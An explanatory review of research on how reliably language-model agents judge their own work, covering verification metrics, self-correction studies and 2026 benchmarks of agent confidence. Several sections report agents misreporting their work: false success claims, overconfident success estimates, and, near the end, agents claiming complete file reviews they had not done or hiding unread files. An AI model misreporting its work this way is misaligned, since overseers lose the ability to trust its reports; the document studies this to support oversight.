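# How reliably language models judge their own multi-step work

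## What does it mean for a model to verify its own work, and how is its reliability measured?

Self-verification is any check a language model uses to decide whether its own work is correct. It matters most for agents, which are language models that work on a task in a loop, calling tools such as a command line and reading the results. An agent often runs for many steps with nobody watching, so it decides when to stop and what to report based on its own judgment of its work. Researchers measure how reliable that judgment is by comparing it with the result of a test the agent does not control.

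Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, reproduce a short run from a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. The agent, which ran on the language model GLM-5.2, had to complete an unfinished proof that n + m = m + n and compile it with Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs mechanically. The agent filled the file's two gaps and ran the compiler, which rejected line 13. The agent concluded that it had applied an equation in the wrong direction, replaced that step and compiled again. This time the compiler finished without an error and wrote its output file, and the agent declared the task complete. The benchmark's grader then passed the work.

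The full record of such a run, with its messages, tool calls and tool results, is a trajectory. The scaffold is the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and stopping rules. Luo and colleagues used a plain scaffold, Terminus-2, which did not include any instruction to check its work, so the model itself chose to compile. The candidate solution is the first complete piece of work in a run that a grader could mark. In this run, it was the file after the agent had filled both gaps and before it first ran the compiler. Ground truth is whether the work does the task, as decided by a test or state check outside the agent's control. Luo and colleagues established it for the candidate by starting a fresh copy of the environment, replaying the agent's commands up to that point and running the official grader, which the candidate failed. The agent never saw this result and could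 judge its work only by the compiler's output.

If the agent had only reread its file and judged it correct, the run would have ended in a false success, where the agent reports that it has finished but its work fails the test.

### The forms of self-verification

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three of the places in a conversation where a model can give its verdict. In a same-turn verdict, the model writes a code patch and rates it in a single response. In a later-turn verdict, the patch appears in the conversation as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In a fresh-context review, the experimenter starts a new conversation and puts the patch in the user's message, so it does not appear as the model's own earlier output. The last two arrangements can use exactly the same patch, so an experimenter can attribute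 any difference in the rating to where the patch appears.

Khullar and colleagues also distinguish on-policy judging, where a model rates what it has just generated, from off-policy judging, where it rates fixed material, often from another model or a person. Developers commonly test a judge on fixed examples, but a working agent judges on-policy, so a good test score may not carry over to the agent's judgments of its own work.

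A model can also give its verdict as a number, such as its estimated probability of success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, define the "probability that I succeed" as the chance that an agent running on a particular model completes a particular task, given the information available at the time of asking. They ask for this estimate before the work starts, at 25, 50 and 75% of the run, and after the patch is complete. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) has the agent state at every step how confident it is that the whole run will eventually succeed. The correctness of the current step would be a poor target because a long task usually allows many valid next actions, and there is no clear label for any one of them.

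Finally, the agent can write a test, run it and read the outcome, as it did with the compiler. This is an executed check, which runs a program or queries the environment and reads the result. A learned judge is a model that reads the work or the trajectory and gives a verdict or score. The distinction is not sharp, because an executed check still needs a model to choose the command and interpret the output. Luo and colleagues count something as verification only if the agent obtains outside evidence about the candidate, which excludes a remark that the code "looks correct". Their definition includes listing a directory to see whether the output file exists, although this doesn't show what the file contains.

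In all these forms the judge and the worker share weights, which means that the same trained model handles both calls. Weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model turns input into output. The prompt, context and tools can still differ, and these can change the verdict a great deal. Kaddour and colleagues describe a failed one-line patch to the OpenLibrary code base that was supposed to expose a search identifier. A reviewer with the standard instruction to estimate whether the patch was correct gave it 85%. A reviewer told to look for bugs traced the code further, found that a later function would drop the new field, and gave it 25%. In another of their cases, which also involved a failed patch, an agent given only the task and the repository put the chance of success at 45%, while an agent also given the finished patch put it at 82%. These are single cases chosen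 as illustrations, but they show that a description of a model checking its own work is incomplete unless it includes what the model was given and what it was told to do.

### Scoring a check against the ground truth

Once each candidate has a ground-truth label and each check has a verdict, every case falls into one of four cells.

| | The check reports an error | The check passes the work |
|---|---|---|
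| The work is incorrect | Detected error | Missed error |
| The work is correct | False alarm | Correct pass |

The error detection rate is the share of incorrect candidates (the top row) in which the check finds an error. The false alarm rate is the share of correct candidates (the bottom row) in which the check reports an error. Pass reliability is the share of candidates passed by the check (the right-hand column) that are correct, which is what someone who receives finished work wants to know. The matching figure for the left-hand column is the share of reported errors that are real. Luo and colleagues add a category for checks that crash, time out or otherwise yield nothing usable, but fewer than 1% of attempted checks in their data ended that way.

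Filling in the table requires judgement. Luo and colleagues had three language models read each trajectory, mark the point at which the candidate was complete and classify what the agent's check had shown. Among trajectories with a full set of labels, all three agreed exactly on the point of completion in 74% and on the verification labels in 85%. On 20 trajectories that people had corrected by hand, the models' accuracy ranged from 77% to 87%. The grader supplies the ground truth mechanically, but the labels for what the agent concluded contain some errors. That alone is reason to be cautious about differences of a few points between agents.

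A stated probability fits into the table only after someone picks a cut-off, such as counting 70% and above as a pass. Raising the cut-off catches more bad work but also raises more false alarms, so each cut-off gives a different table. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all cut-offs. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. For example, if two successful runs score 90 and 60 and two failed runs score 80 and 50, the success scores higher in three of the four possible success-failure pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75.

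Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed success rates. When a calibrated agent gives runs an 80% chance of success, about 80% of them succeed. Expected calibration error measures the mismatch by sorting predictions into bins and averaging the gap between mean confidence and success rate in each bin, weighted by bin size. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with success as 1 and failure as 0. Kaddour and colleagues also report overconfidence, the average estimate minus the share of tasks that succeeded. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) treats AUROC, the Brier score and expected calibration error as the standard set, and most recent work reports some mix of these.

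A model's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still have a poor AUROC, or the reverse. If an agent succeeds on 30% of tasks and states 30% confidence on every one, its calibration is perfect but its AUROC is 0.5, so its scores are useless for deciding which patch to inspect. More often, agents' scores are useful for ranking but poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that stated confidence exceeded the observed success rate with all three of its methods, and concludes that such scores can be used for ranking but not as probabilities unless they are corrected. This correction is easy to make from outside the model, given past outcomes to fit it to. For one model, Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve from stated to actual success and cut the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. The AUROC stayed at a weak 0.58 because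 the curve preserves the order of the scores, and improving that order would require information the scores don't contain.

### What a pass is worth

The error detection rate and the false alarm rate describe the check. Pass reliability depends on something else as well: the base rate, which is the share of attempts that succeed before anyone applies a check. Bayes' rule connects them. With b for the base rate, c for the share of good work that the check passes and d for the error detection rate,

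pass reliability = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × (1 − d)).

A check's pass reliability, the share of the attempts it passes that are actually good, depends on how many of the attempts were good to begin with. For example, a check might catch 60% of bad work and pass 90% of good work. If 30 of 100 attempts at hard tasks are good, the check passes 27 of those and 28 of the 70 bad ones, so its pass reliability is about 49%. On easier tasks, where 80 of 100 attempts are good, the same check passes 72 good attempts and 8 bad ones, so its pass reliability is 90%.

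The check is the same in both cases. A pass multiplies the odds that the work is good by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, whatever the tasks are like. This raises the odds from 3:7 to roughly even on the hard set, and from 4:1 to 9:1 on the easy set. Whether work that passes is good is therefore close to a coin toss on the hard set, while a pass is fairly good evidence on the easy set. For work that passes on the hard set to have a 90% chance of being good, the check would have to catch about 96% of the bad work while still passing 90% of the good work.

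Error reports, by contrast, are more reliable on the hard tasks, where 42 of the 45 reported errors (93%) are real, compared with 12 of 20 (60%) on the easy ones. An agent that acts on every error report on easy tasks will therefore spend a good part of its effort changing work that was already correct.

In data from Luo and colleagues, the reliability of a pass also depends on how often the agent's work is correct to begin with. The small model Qwen3.5-9B got only 12% of its candidates right. Its checks caught 70% of the incorrect ones, but only 30% of the candidates that passed were correct. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, got 49% of its candidates right on the same tasks. Its checks caught only 58% of the incorrect ones, yet 67% of the candidates that passed were correct. Most of Opus 4.8's lead in pass reliability comes from having produced better work, so that measure alone would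 greatly overstate its advantage as a checker. The base rate of correct work depends on both the agent and the tasks, so a pass reliability measured on one benchmark does not transfer to a job where the agent succeeds more or less often.

### The self-correction debate of 2023 and 2024

Researchers first debated these questions in work on self-correction, in which a model checks its answer and then revises it. The early experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of the time, which newer models have since replaced, so their figures show what people had reason to believe then.

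Early work assumed that a model can usefully criticise itself. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), one model wrote an answer, commented on it and rewrote it, for up to four rounds and without extra training. The average gain over seven tasks was about 20 percentage points, but it varied widely by task. GPT-4's score for writing dialogue rose from 25.4 to 74.6, while its score on mathematics rose only from 92.9 to 93.1. Madaan and colleagues attributed the poor result in mathematics to the model's failure to detect its errors, since ChatGPT commented that everything looked good on 94% of its own solutions. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents, which wrote themselves a note after a failed attempt and read it before the next. For programming tasks, the model checked its code with up to six unit tests (small programs that compare a function's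 output with the expected one) that it had written itself. The method scored 91% on HumanEval, a set of Python problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. On MBPP, a similar set, it scored 77%, slightly below GPT-4 alone at 80%. Of the solutions that passed the model's own tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval and 16.3% on MBPP. GPT-4 alone solved about 80% of both sets, so its unaided accuracy cannot explain that gap, and weaker tests on MBPP are the more likely cause. When Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and kept only the reflection, accuracy on 50 hard problems in the language Rust fell to 52%, below the 60% that the model reached without self-correction.

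Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, then tested what they called intrinsic self-correction, in which a model revises its answers without outside feedback. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. The sample was only 200 questions, so the first drop amounts to eight answers, but accuracy also fell for the other models in at least one round on each of the two larger question sets. GPT-4's high starting accuracy explains part of its decline. It had 9 wrong answers to fix and 191 right ones that it could make wrong, so even a low false alarm rate can do more harm than good. Huang and colleagues also found that some of the gains reported in earlier studies depended on the answer key, which experimenters had used to stop the revisions once an answer was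 correct. Other gains came from weak first prompts. On one of the *Self-Refine* tasks, a first prompt that stated all the requirements gave a score of 81.8, and self-correction then lowered it to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, surveyed earlier studies and sorted their conflicting results by the source of the feedback. They found no earlier work in which a model, prompted only to criticise itself, improved its answers on general tasks under fair conditions. Self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, such as from a code interpreter or search engine, and when developers had fine-tuned a model on large amounts of correction data. It also worked on tasks whose answers are unusually easy to check, such as arithmetic puzzles with a known target number. They concluded that the bottleneck was feedback, since models could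 generally revise well once told what was wrong. By this classification, the Coq run is correction with external feedback, because the compiler found the error.

The survey covered work up to May 2024. A later addition mentions OpenAI's o1, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to recognise and fix its own mistakes. None of the earlier studies with negative results had tested this model. The question remains unsettled. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) still holds, in its literature review, that when intrinsic correction succeeds, the signal typically comes from an external source. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) calls the evidence mixed and looks to the type of task for an explanation. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) counts how often models keep right answers separately from how often they fix wrong ones, and asks whether signals available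 before a revision can be used to decide when to attempt one.

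## Does an agent's own verdict track whether the task succeeded?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that an agent's own verdict tracks success only loosely. Luo and colleagues let ten agents run any checks they liked and compared the results with the official grade. Kaddour and colleagues asked three models to estimate the probability of success, letting them read code but not run it. In both studies, the models accepted a large share of failed work. Agents have judged their work better in some other settings, and the newest models are almost always right about whether they have completed a formal mathematical proof.

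### Grading the first complete attempt

Luo and colleagues had ten models attempt each of the 89 tasks in TerminalBench 2.1 three times, which gave about 267 trajectories per model. Six of the models belong to the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 families, and the other four are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.2. To tell whether an agent's first check of its work was accurate, Luo and colleagues needed to know whether the work was correct at that moment. They could not use the final grade for this, because an agent that finds an error usually changes the work afterwards.

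They therefore graded the first complete candidate, which three language models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3) located without seeing any grades. The models marked the exact tool call that completed the candidate, because agents often write a file and test it in one step, and replaying the whole step would include the test.

The annotators next read the first round of checks, which starts with the first check of the candidate and ends just before the agent changes anything in response. If any output in that round contradicted the task, they labelled the round as exposing an error. If some output matched what the check was testing for and nothing contradicted the task, they labelled it a pass. Luo and colleagues kept a label when at least two of the three annotators agreed on it exactly. For the 4% of trajectories without a majority, they used DeepSeek-V4-Pro's labels. The replay and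 grading then gave a usable result for 98% of the 2,549 candidates they tried.

The annotators relied on what a command printed, so they counted a printed error as detected even if the agent overlooked it. The detection rates may therefore slightly overstate how often agents notice errors. A pass, however, required very little evidence. Luo and colleagues illustrate self-verification with an agent that writes a script to wait for a database and then start a program. The agent tests the script on a realistic database address and finds that it reads the host and port as the database's name. If the agent had only checked the script's syntax, it would probably have found nothing wrong, and the annotators would have recorded a pass.

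### What the checks caught and missed

On average, the agents checked their work after producing a first candidate in 99.5% of trajectories, and no model fell below 98%. But these checks exposed an error in only 61.4% of the incorrect candidates. When a check reported an error, the candidate was incorrect 92.7% of the time, while only 51.5% of the candidates that passed were correct. After a check exposed a real error, the agent finished with correct work in 49.4% of cases.

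These averages cover ten quite different models. The table lists the percentages for each model, ordered by how often the first candidate was correct.

| Model | First candidate correct | Incorrect candidates caught | Error reports that were right | Passed candidates that were correct | Caught errors repaired | Final work correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12 | 70 | 99 | 30 | 24 | 27 |
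| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 20 | 72 | 96 | 44 | 25 | 38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 21 | 66 | 96 | 42 | 33 | 46 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 25 | 63 | 95 | 45 | 36 | 48 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 25 | 71 | 95 | 51 | 31 | 45 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32 | 63 | 93 | 54 | 55 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41 | 49 | 89 | 56 | 68 | 77 |
| GLM-5.2 | 45 | 54 | 92 | 63 | 76 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49 | 58 | 85 | 67 | 71 | 78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49 | 50 | 87 | 64 | 75 | 79 |

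The four strongest agents have the lowest detection rates. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 caught between 49% and 58% of their incorrect candidates, while the Qwen models caught between 63% and 72%. The strong models may have errors that are harder to catch, rather than being worse at checking. Weaker models probably write more programs that crash on the first run, which are easy to catch. A strong model's errors are more likely to be misreadings of the task or mishandled unusual cases, which its own checks can easily miss too. Separating checking ability from the difficulty of the errors would require an experiment in which several models check the same candidates.

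A passing verdict from Qwen3.5-9B on its own work roughly triples the odds that the work is correct, while one from GPT-5.5 multiplies them by only about 1.8. GPT-5.5's passing verdicts are still more reliable, but only because its first attempts are more often correct.

The repair rates only partly support the earlier conclusion of Kamoi and colleagues that models could generally revise well once told what was wrong. The smaller Qwen models fixed the work in only a quarter to a third of cases, even though they had evidence of a real error. One possible reason is that a failed check points to one defect in a candidate that has several. The strongest agents fit the conclusion better, repairing about three quarters of the errors they caught.

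Luo and colleagues also report a correlation of r = 0.98 between repair success and final accuracy across the ten models. Part of this correlation is automatic, because every repaired run counts towards final accuracy. A model that is good at the tasks will also tend to be good at repairs. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that better repair alone would raise a model's score by much.

### What later work adds

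Although the checks are unreliable, the agents' work after their first complete attempt raised average accuracy by 25.4 points, from 31.9% to 57.3%. The gains ranged from 14.6 points for Qwen3.5-9B to 36.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Stopping every agent at its first complete attempt would have lost more than 40% of the eventual successes.

Only part of this gain comes from errors that the first round of checks exposed. Multiplying each model's share of incorrect candidates by the share caught and the share repaired puts that part at 18 or 19 points on average. This rough calculation from published averages suggests that the remaining 7 points or so came from later changes, mostly to candidates that had passed their first checks. Agents often keep working after a pass and sometimes find the problem later.

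The 51.5% figure is therefore not the chance that an agent's finished work is correct. An agent that declared success at the end of every run would be right as often as its final answers are, which is 57% of the time on average and 79% for GPT-5.5. The annotators also had to mark the earliest complete attempt even if the agent called it preliminary, so some of the incorrect candidates were drafts the agent did not intend to submit.

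The labels and the scaffold also limit the findings. Language models placed the candidate boundaries and classified the checks. One of these annotators, GLM-5.2, was also one of the ten agents, so it helped label its own runs. All the agents used the plain Terminus-2 scaffold. Luo and colleagues argue that this makes the near-universal checking more notable, but they accept that other scaffolds could change how and how often agents check. A product that makes its agent run a project's test suite before finishing could have quite different detection rates. Luo and colleagues also use these findings in a method for training smaller models to check their work.

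### Stated probabilities of success

An agent that gives only a coarse verdict, such as a pass or an error report, might still have a good sense of which work is doubtful. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks drawn at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real code bases. The tasks are fairly large, requiring changes to an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted them. A separate agent, running on the same model with a fresh context, then estimated the chance that the attempt had succeeded.

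Before the work began, the estimating agent had the task and the repository. During the run, it also had the trajectory so far. Afterwards, it had the task and the repository with the finished patch in place. It could never run code, because Kaddour and colleagues wanted to keep it from seeing test results. Their results therefore don't show how well an agent judges its work when it can test it.

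The table gives the mean estimate, followed in brackets by the AUROC.

| When and how the agent gave its estimate | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any work | 70% (0.62) | 99% (0.53) | 64% (0.64) |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 58% (0.62) |
| Halfway through | 63% (0.51) | 80% (0.64) | 37% (0.52) |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% (0.53) | 67% (0.64) | 17% (0.52) |
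| After the patch | 73% (0.58) | 77% (0.51) | 61% (0.55) |
| After the patch, with an instruction to find bugs | 61% (0.55) | 62% (0.57) | 47% (0.64) |
| *Tasks actually solved* | *35%* | *22%* | *27%* |

After reading the finished patch, all three models estimated their chance of success, on average, at more than twice their actual success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of the estimates for solved tasks were below 30%. Before starting work, Gemini put its chance of success at 99% on average, so its estimates could barely distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

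The models' high estimates were more of a problem because they barely separated the patches that worked from those that failed, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. A team that used these scores to decide which patches a person should inspect would have done little better than picking at random.

Agreement between models didn't make their predictions reliable either. Before starting work, all three made the same prediction (pass or fail, with 50% as the dividing line) on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were correct.

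For all three models, estimates made before any work ranked tasks slightly better than those made after the patch, though the evidence for a real difference is thin. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer, who then thinks less about what makes the task difficult. GPT's AUROC was 0.62 before the work (95% interval 0.50 to 0.75) and 0.58 after the patch (0.46 to 0.70). For Claude, the two intervals were 0.49 to 0.78 and 0.42 to 0.67. With 100 tasks and as few as 22 successes, it is safer to conclude that seeing the finished patch did not visibly help.

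### Why confidence falls during a run

Confidence fell over the course of the run in 71% of GPT's attempts and 97% of Claude's. This drop would be useful if it were steeper in runs that were going to fail, because a developer could then stop those runs early or call in a person.

Confidence did not fall more steeply in runs that failed. Average confidence in runs that eventually succeeded and runs that eventually failed stayed within five points of each other throughout. Claude's falls in confidence correlated weakly with the outcome, but in the wrong direction: its confidence dropped by 46 points in runs that succeeded and by 38 in runs that failed. Gemini is a possible exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 by the halfway point, although the size of its fall in confidence was not significantly related to the outcome.

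Claude's results show that these estimates can depend very little on the quality of the work. Three quarters of the way through a run, its mean estimate was 17%, below its real success rate of 27%. Once the patch was complete, the mean estimate was 61%. The last quarter of a run can improve the work, but nothing in the results suggests that it improved enough to justify a rise of 44 points. The earlier estimate was probably lower partly because the work was unfinished. The prompts also differed. During the run, the agent had to look for signs of confusion, and afterwards it had to estimate whether the patch was correct.

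### What bug-finding prompts changed

Kaddour and colleagues also tested a reviewer instructed to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps before estimating the chance of success. This lowered the estimates and brought them closer to the real success rates. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude.

When most of the work fails, any prompt that lowers a model's estimates of success will improve its calibration. Such a prompt helps distinguish good patches from bad ones only if it lowers the estimates more for the bad ones. GPT's estimates fell by nearly the same amount on both, 11 points on solved tasks and 12 on failed ones. A correction fitted to past results is a far better way to lower all the estimates by a similar amount.

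For the other two models, the estimates fell more on failed tasks than on solved ones. Claude's dropped by 16 points on failed tasks and 8 on solved ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. Their AUROC also rose, from 0.55 to 0.64 for Claude and from 0.51 to 0.57 for Gemini. The reviewer seems to have gained real information about the patches, perhaps by reading the code more thoroughly. It took an average of 23 steps instead of 13, and the cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52. But with only 100 tasks, differences of this size could still be chance (p = 0.09 for Claude and 0.18 for Gemini). Even with the bug-finding prompt, 45% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, down from 72% with the standard prompt.

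### How far faulty tests could explain the gap

All of these comparisons treat the benchmark's hidden tests as the truth, but many of those tests are faulty. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken. An automated pipeline with human review counted 27.4% of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a group of experienced engineers counted 34.1%. In some of these tasks, the tests require details missing from the task description, so they reject patches that do what the task asked, and an agent that rated such a patch at 90% could have been right.

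Broken tests can explain only some of the overconfidence. Suppose that 30 of the 100 sampled tasks were broken, and that in every one of them the tests rejected a correct patch. The true success rates would then be 65% for GPT, 52% for Gemini and 57% for Claude. Their mean estimates were 73%, 77% and 61%, so GPT would still be overconfident by 8 points, Gemini by 25 and Claude by 4.

These adjusted rates are upper bounds, and the true rates are probably a good deal lower, because the agents are unlikely to have written a correct patch for every broken task. Some tests also have the opposite fault and let incomplete patches pass because they cover too little of the requested feature. This was the label engineers chose most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks. OpenAI also reports that the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, yet no model could score much above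 70% if every broken task rejected every patch. However, a random sample of 100 tasks could easily include a few more than 30 broken ones, so GPT's remaining 8 points are less certain than Gemini's 25.

Faulty grades would also make the models look worse at ranking their patches. A correct patch that the tests reject counts as a failure, but it will score higher than a recorded success about half the time, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. Under the same extreme assumption, and if wrongly rejected patches received scores like those of other correct patches, the corrected AUROC after the patch would be about 0.65 for GPT, 0.58 for Claude and 0.52 for Gemini. Faulty tests might therefore explain most of Claude's overconfidence, but even with this correction, none of the models' scores would distinguish working patches from broken ones well.

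### Ranking attempts and stating probabilities

Agents have ranked their attempts much better in some other experiments. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) includes estimates that four models gave after finishing a run. On SWE-bench Verified, an older set of coding tasks that also has known faults, the estimates had AUROCs from 0.70 to 0.83. Their calibration error ranged from 0.11 for the best model to 0.50 for the worst, which still had an AUROC of 0.70.

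Differences in models and tasks may explain part of the gap between these AUROCs and the 0.51 to 0.58 on SWE-bench Pro. The available information may also matter, since an estimate based on a whole run can use errors and test output, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewer received only the final patch.

How well an agent's verdict tracks success depends on the type of task. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, the four models reached AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.94. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated everyday apps, the average was 0.72 and the lowest was 0.58. *Confidence Comes from Experience* attributes the weaker result to failed runs that appear error-free. Such runs are common in this kind of work, and *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports false-success rates between 13% and 89%, depending on the model, in customer-service and app tasks.

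*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* similarly shows that GPT-5.1's confidence can rank runs well on one kind of task and poorly on another. When the model was simply asked for its confidence at each step, the last value before the end of a run had an AUROC of 0.86 in a simulated web shop and 0.85 in a simulated household. On REAL, a set of tasks on copies of real websites, the AUROC was 0.42, slightly worse than chance. The model's calibration error ranged from 0.24 to 0.66 across all the prompts and benchmarks.

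A high AUROC can also have little to do with self-knowledge. In the household simulation, failed runs are usually much longer than successful ones. One score that combines an agent's confidence across all its steps falls as the run gets longer, and it reached AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.96. With random numbers in place of the confidence values, the same score reached 0.92 to 0.94. The number of steps alone predicted failure better, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.99.

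*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* separates three reasons why a confidence score given during a run might rank well:

- The task is easy.
- This particular attempt is going well.
- The run is close to its end.

An ordinary AUROC mixes a model's ability to judge its own work with the effects of task difficulty and position in the run. Comparing only attempts at the same task removes the effect of difficulty, and comparing them only at the same step removes the effect of position. Before any special training, the confidence of the small model Qwen2.5-7B had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.58 in three simulated environments. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86. After controlling for those two factors, the AUROC of the model's confidence in ranking steps was 0.48 to 0.53, close to chance.

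How a developer can use a score depends on which of these reasons explains it. If the agent merely recognises hard tasks, its score can help a developer decide which tasks to give to a person, but not which of five attempts at one task is best, because the difficulty is the same for all five.

### Newer models

All three models in Kaddour and colleagues' study now have stronger successors. Solving more tasks reduces a model's overconfidence even if its predictions stay the same. A model that predicts a 73% success rate is very overconfident if it solves 35% of its tasks, but slightly underconfident if it solves 80%. However, *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which tested 15 models on 200 single questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

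The most favourable result so far comes from formal mathematics. In *AutoformBench* (2026), agents write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and then report whether they have solved the problem. The nine models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Of 2,969 final reports, 2,959 agreed with an independent grader, and the other ten claimed success for work that had failed. The 2,959 include correct reports of failure, and the total excludes 100 attempts without a recorded report.

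Claude Opus 4.8 was right in all 341 of its reports on these problems, but in the terminal tasks its first round of checks caught only 58% of its incorrect candidate solutions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers final reports and the second covers first attempts, but part of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Lean's checker tests most of what the grader will later check, whereas many terminal tasks have requirements that no single command tests.

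*CodeActionBench* (2026) had agents write code to move objects with a robot and judge the outcome from camera images and sensor readings. GPT-6 Astra claimed success in 54 of its 55 successful attempts, and Claude Opus 5 did so in 36 of 37 with one scaffold and 30 of 34 with another. These models seldom failed to report a success, but the figures do not give the share of their success claims that were true, which is what matters to someone relying on those claims.

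Agents still report poorly on how thoroughly they have worked. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the Tara Research Team (2026) asked twelve recent agents to review a set of files, and in 67.9% of runs the agents did not read them all. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the agent either claimed a complete review in its final message or did not mention the unread files, so more than half of all runs ended with a misleading report. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) also found overclaiming in 77 of 100 research runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and in 86 of 100 by Opus 4.8.

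In the file reviews, the agent could see from its own trajectory which files it had opened, so it could have reported this accurately without any further test. Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review also missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

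## Why does a model judge its own work leniently?

There are at least three possible reasons why models accept so much of their own failed work. A model may treat what it has already written as settled. It may lack the knowledge needed to spot an error, both when it does the work and when it reviews it. Or the finished work may look right to any reader who does not run it.

Each explanation predicts a different result. If a model treats its earlier output as settled, it should judge the same work more strictly in a new conversation. If it lacks the knowledge to judge the work, neither a new conversation nor asking the same model several times will help. If finished work just looks right, other models should overrate it too. Each explanation has some support, but only the effect of where the work appears in the conversation has been cleanly tested.

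### The same patch in a different place

Khullar and colleagues kept a patch the same and changed only where it appeared. They used issues from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, and kept those that an older model, Llama 70B, had failed to solve. A model received each issue with the relevant code and wrote a patch in a single pass. A patch counted as correct if it passed the benchmark's tests.

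The model also rated the patch from 1 (completely incorrect) to 10 (fully correct) in the same turn, a later turn or a fresh context. The fresh-context prompt described the patch as proposed and did not mention an author.

The ratings had an AUROC of 0.99 in the fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn and 0.89 in the same turn. The model would therefore rank a failing patch above a passing one about 1 time in 100 in the fresh context and 11 times in 100 in the same turn. Ratings of incorrect patches rose the most, which brought them closer to the ratings of correct ones. Khullar and colleagues call this self-attribution bias, the tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation implies that the model took it. The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, but the matching figure's caption describes GPT-5 rating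 its own code.

The ratings became less accurate only when the model judged its own patch in its own earlier turn. When another model's patch appeared in that turn, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The model also judged its own patches just as well when they appeared in the user's message. One possible reason is that a model finds its own output more predictable than other text. Earlier work reviewed by Khullar and colleagues had linked this predictability to higher scores.

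Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote a patch made little difference to its ratings of the patch's security risk; they did not test this on ratings of correctness. When the patch was in the user's message, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other, whether the prompt credited the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the bias in its risk ratings either. Telling an agent to treat its work as a stranger's while leaving that work in the agent's own turn therefore probably would not help much, although the study did not test that exact instruction.

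These results fit the idea that a model treats its earlier turn as a commitment, but they don't show what happens inside the model. Khullar and colleagues also tested only short exchanges, not runs with many turns.

### The self-correction blind spot

In those experiments, the model gave a rating when asked, but during a run an agent often has to notice an error without being asked. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by placing the same error either in the model's own output or in the user's message. In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals. When the model's reply already contained the words "The answer is 3" and the model had to continue from there, it ended the reply without comment. When the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, the model corrected the user.

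The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 solutions to school mathematics problems with an error inserted by GPT-4.1, and 448 solutions to harder problems containing errors that language models had actually made. The model under test had not made any of these errors. Tsui used inserted errors to separate two kinds of failure. A model that corrects an error in the user's message has the knowledge to correct it, so its failure to correct the same error in its own output must have another cause.

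The blind spot measures the size of this gap:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's output / accuracy with the error in the user's message).

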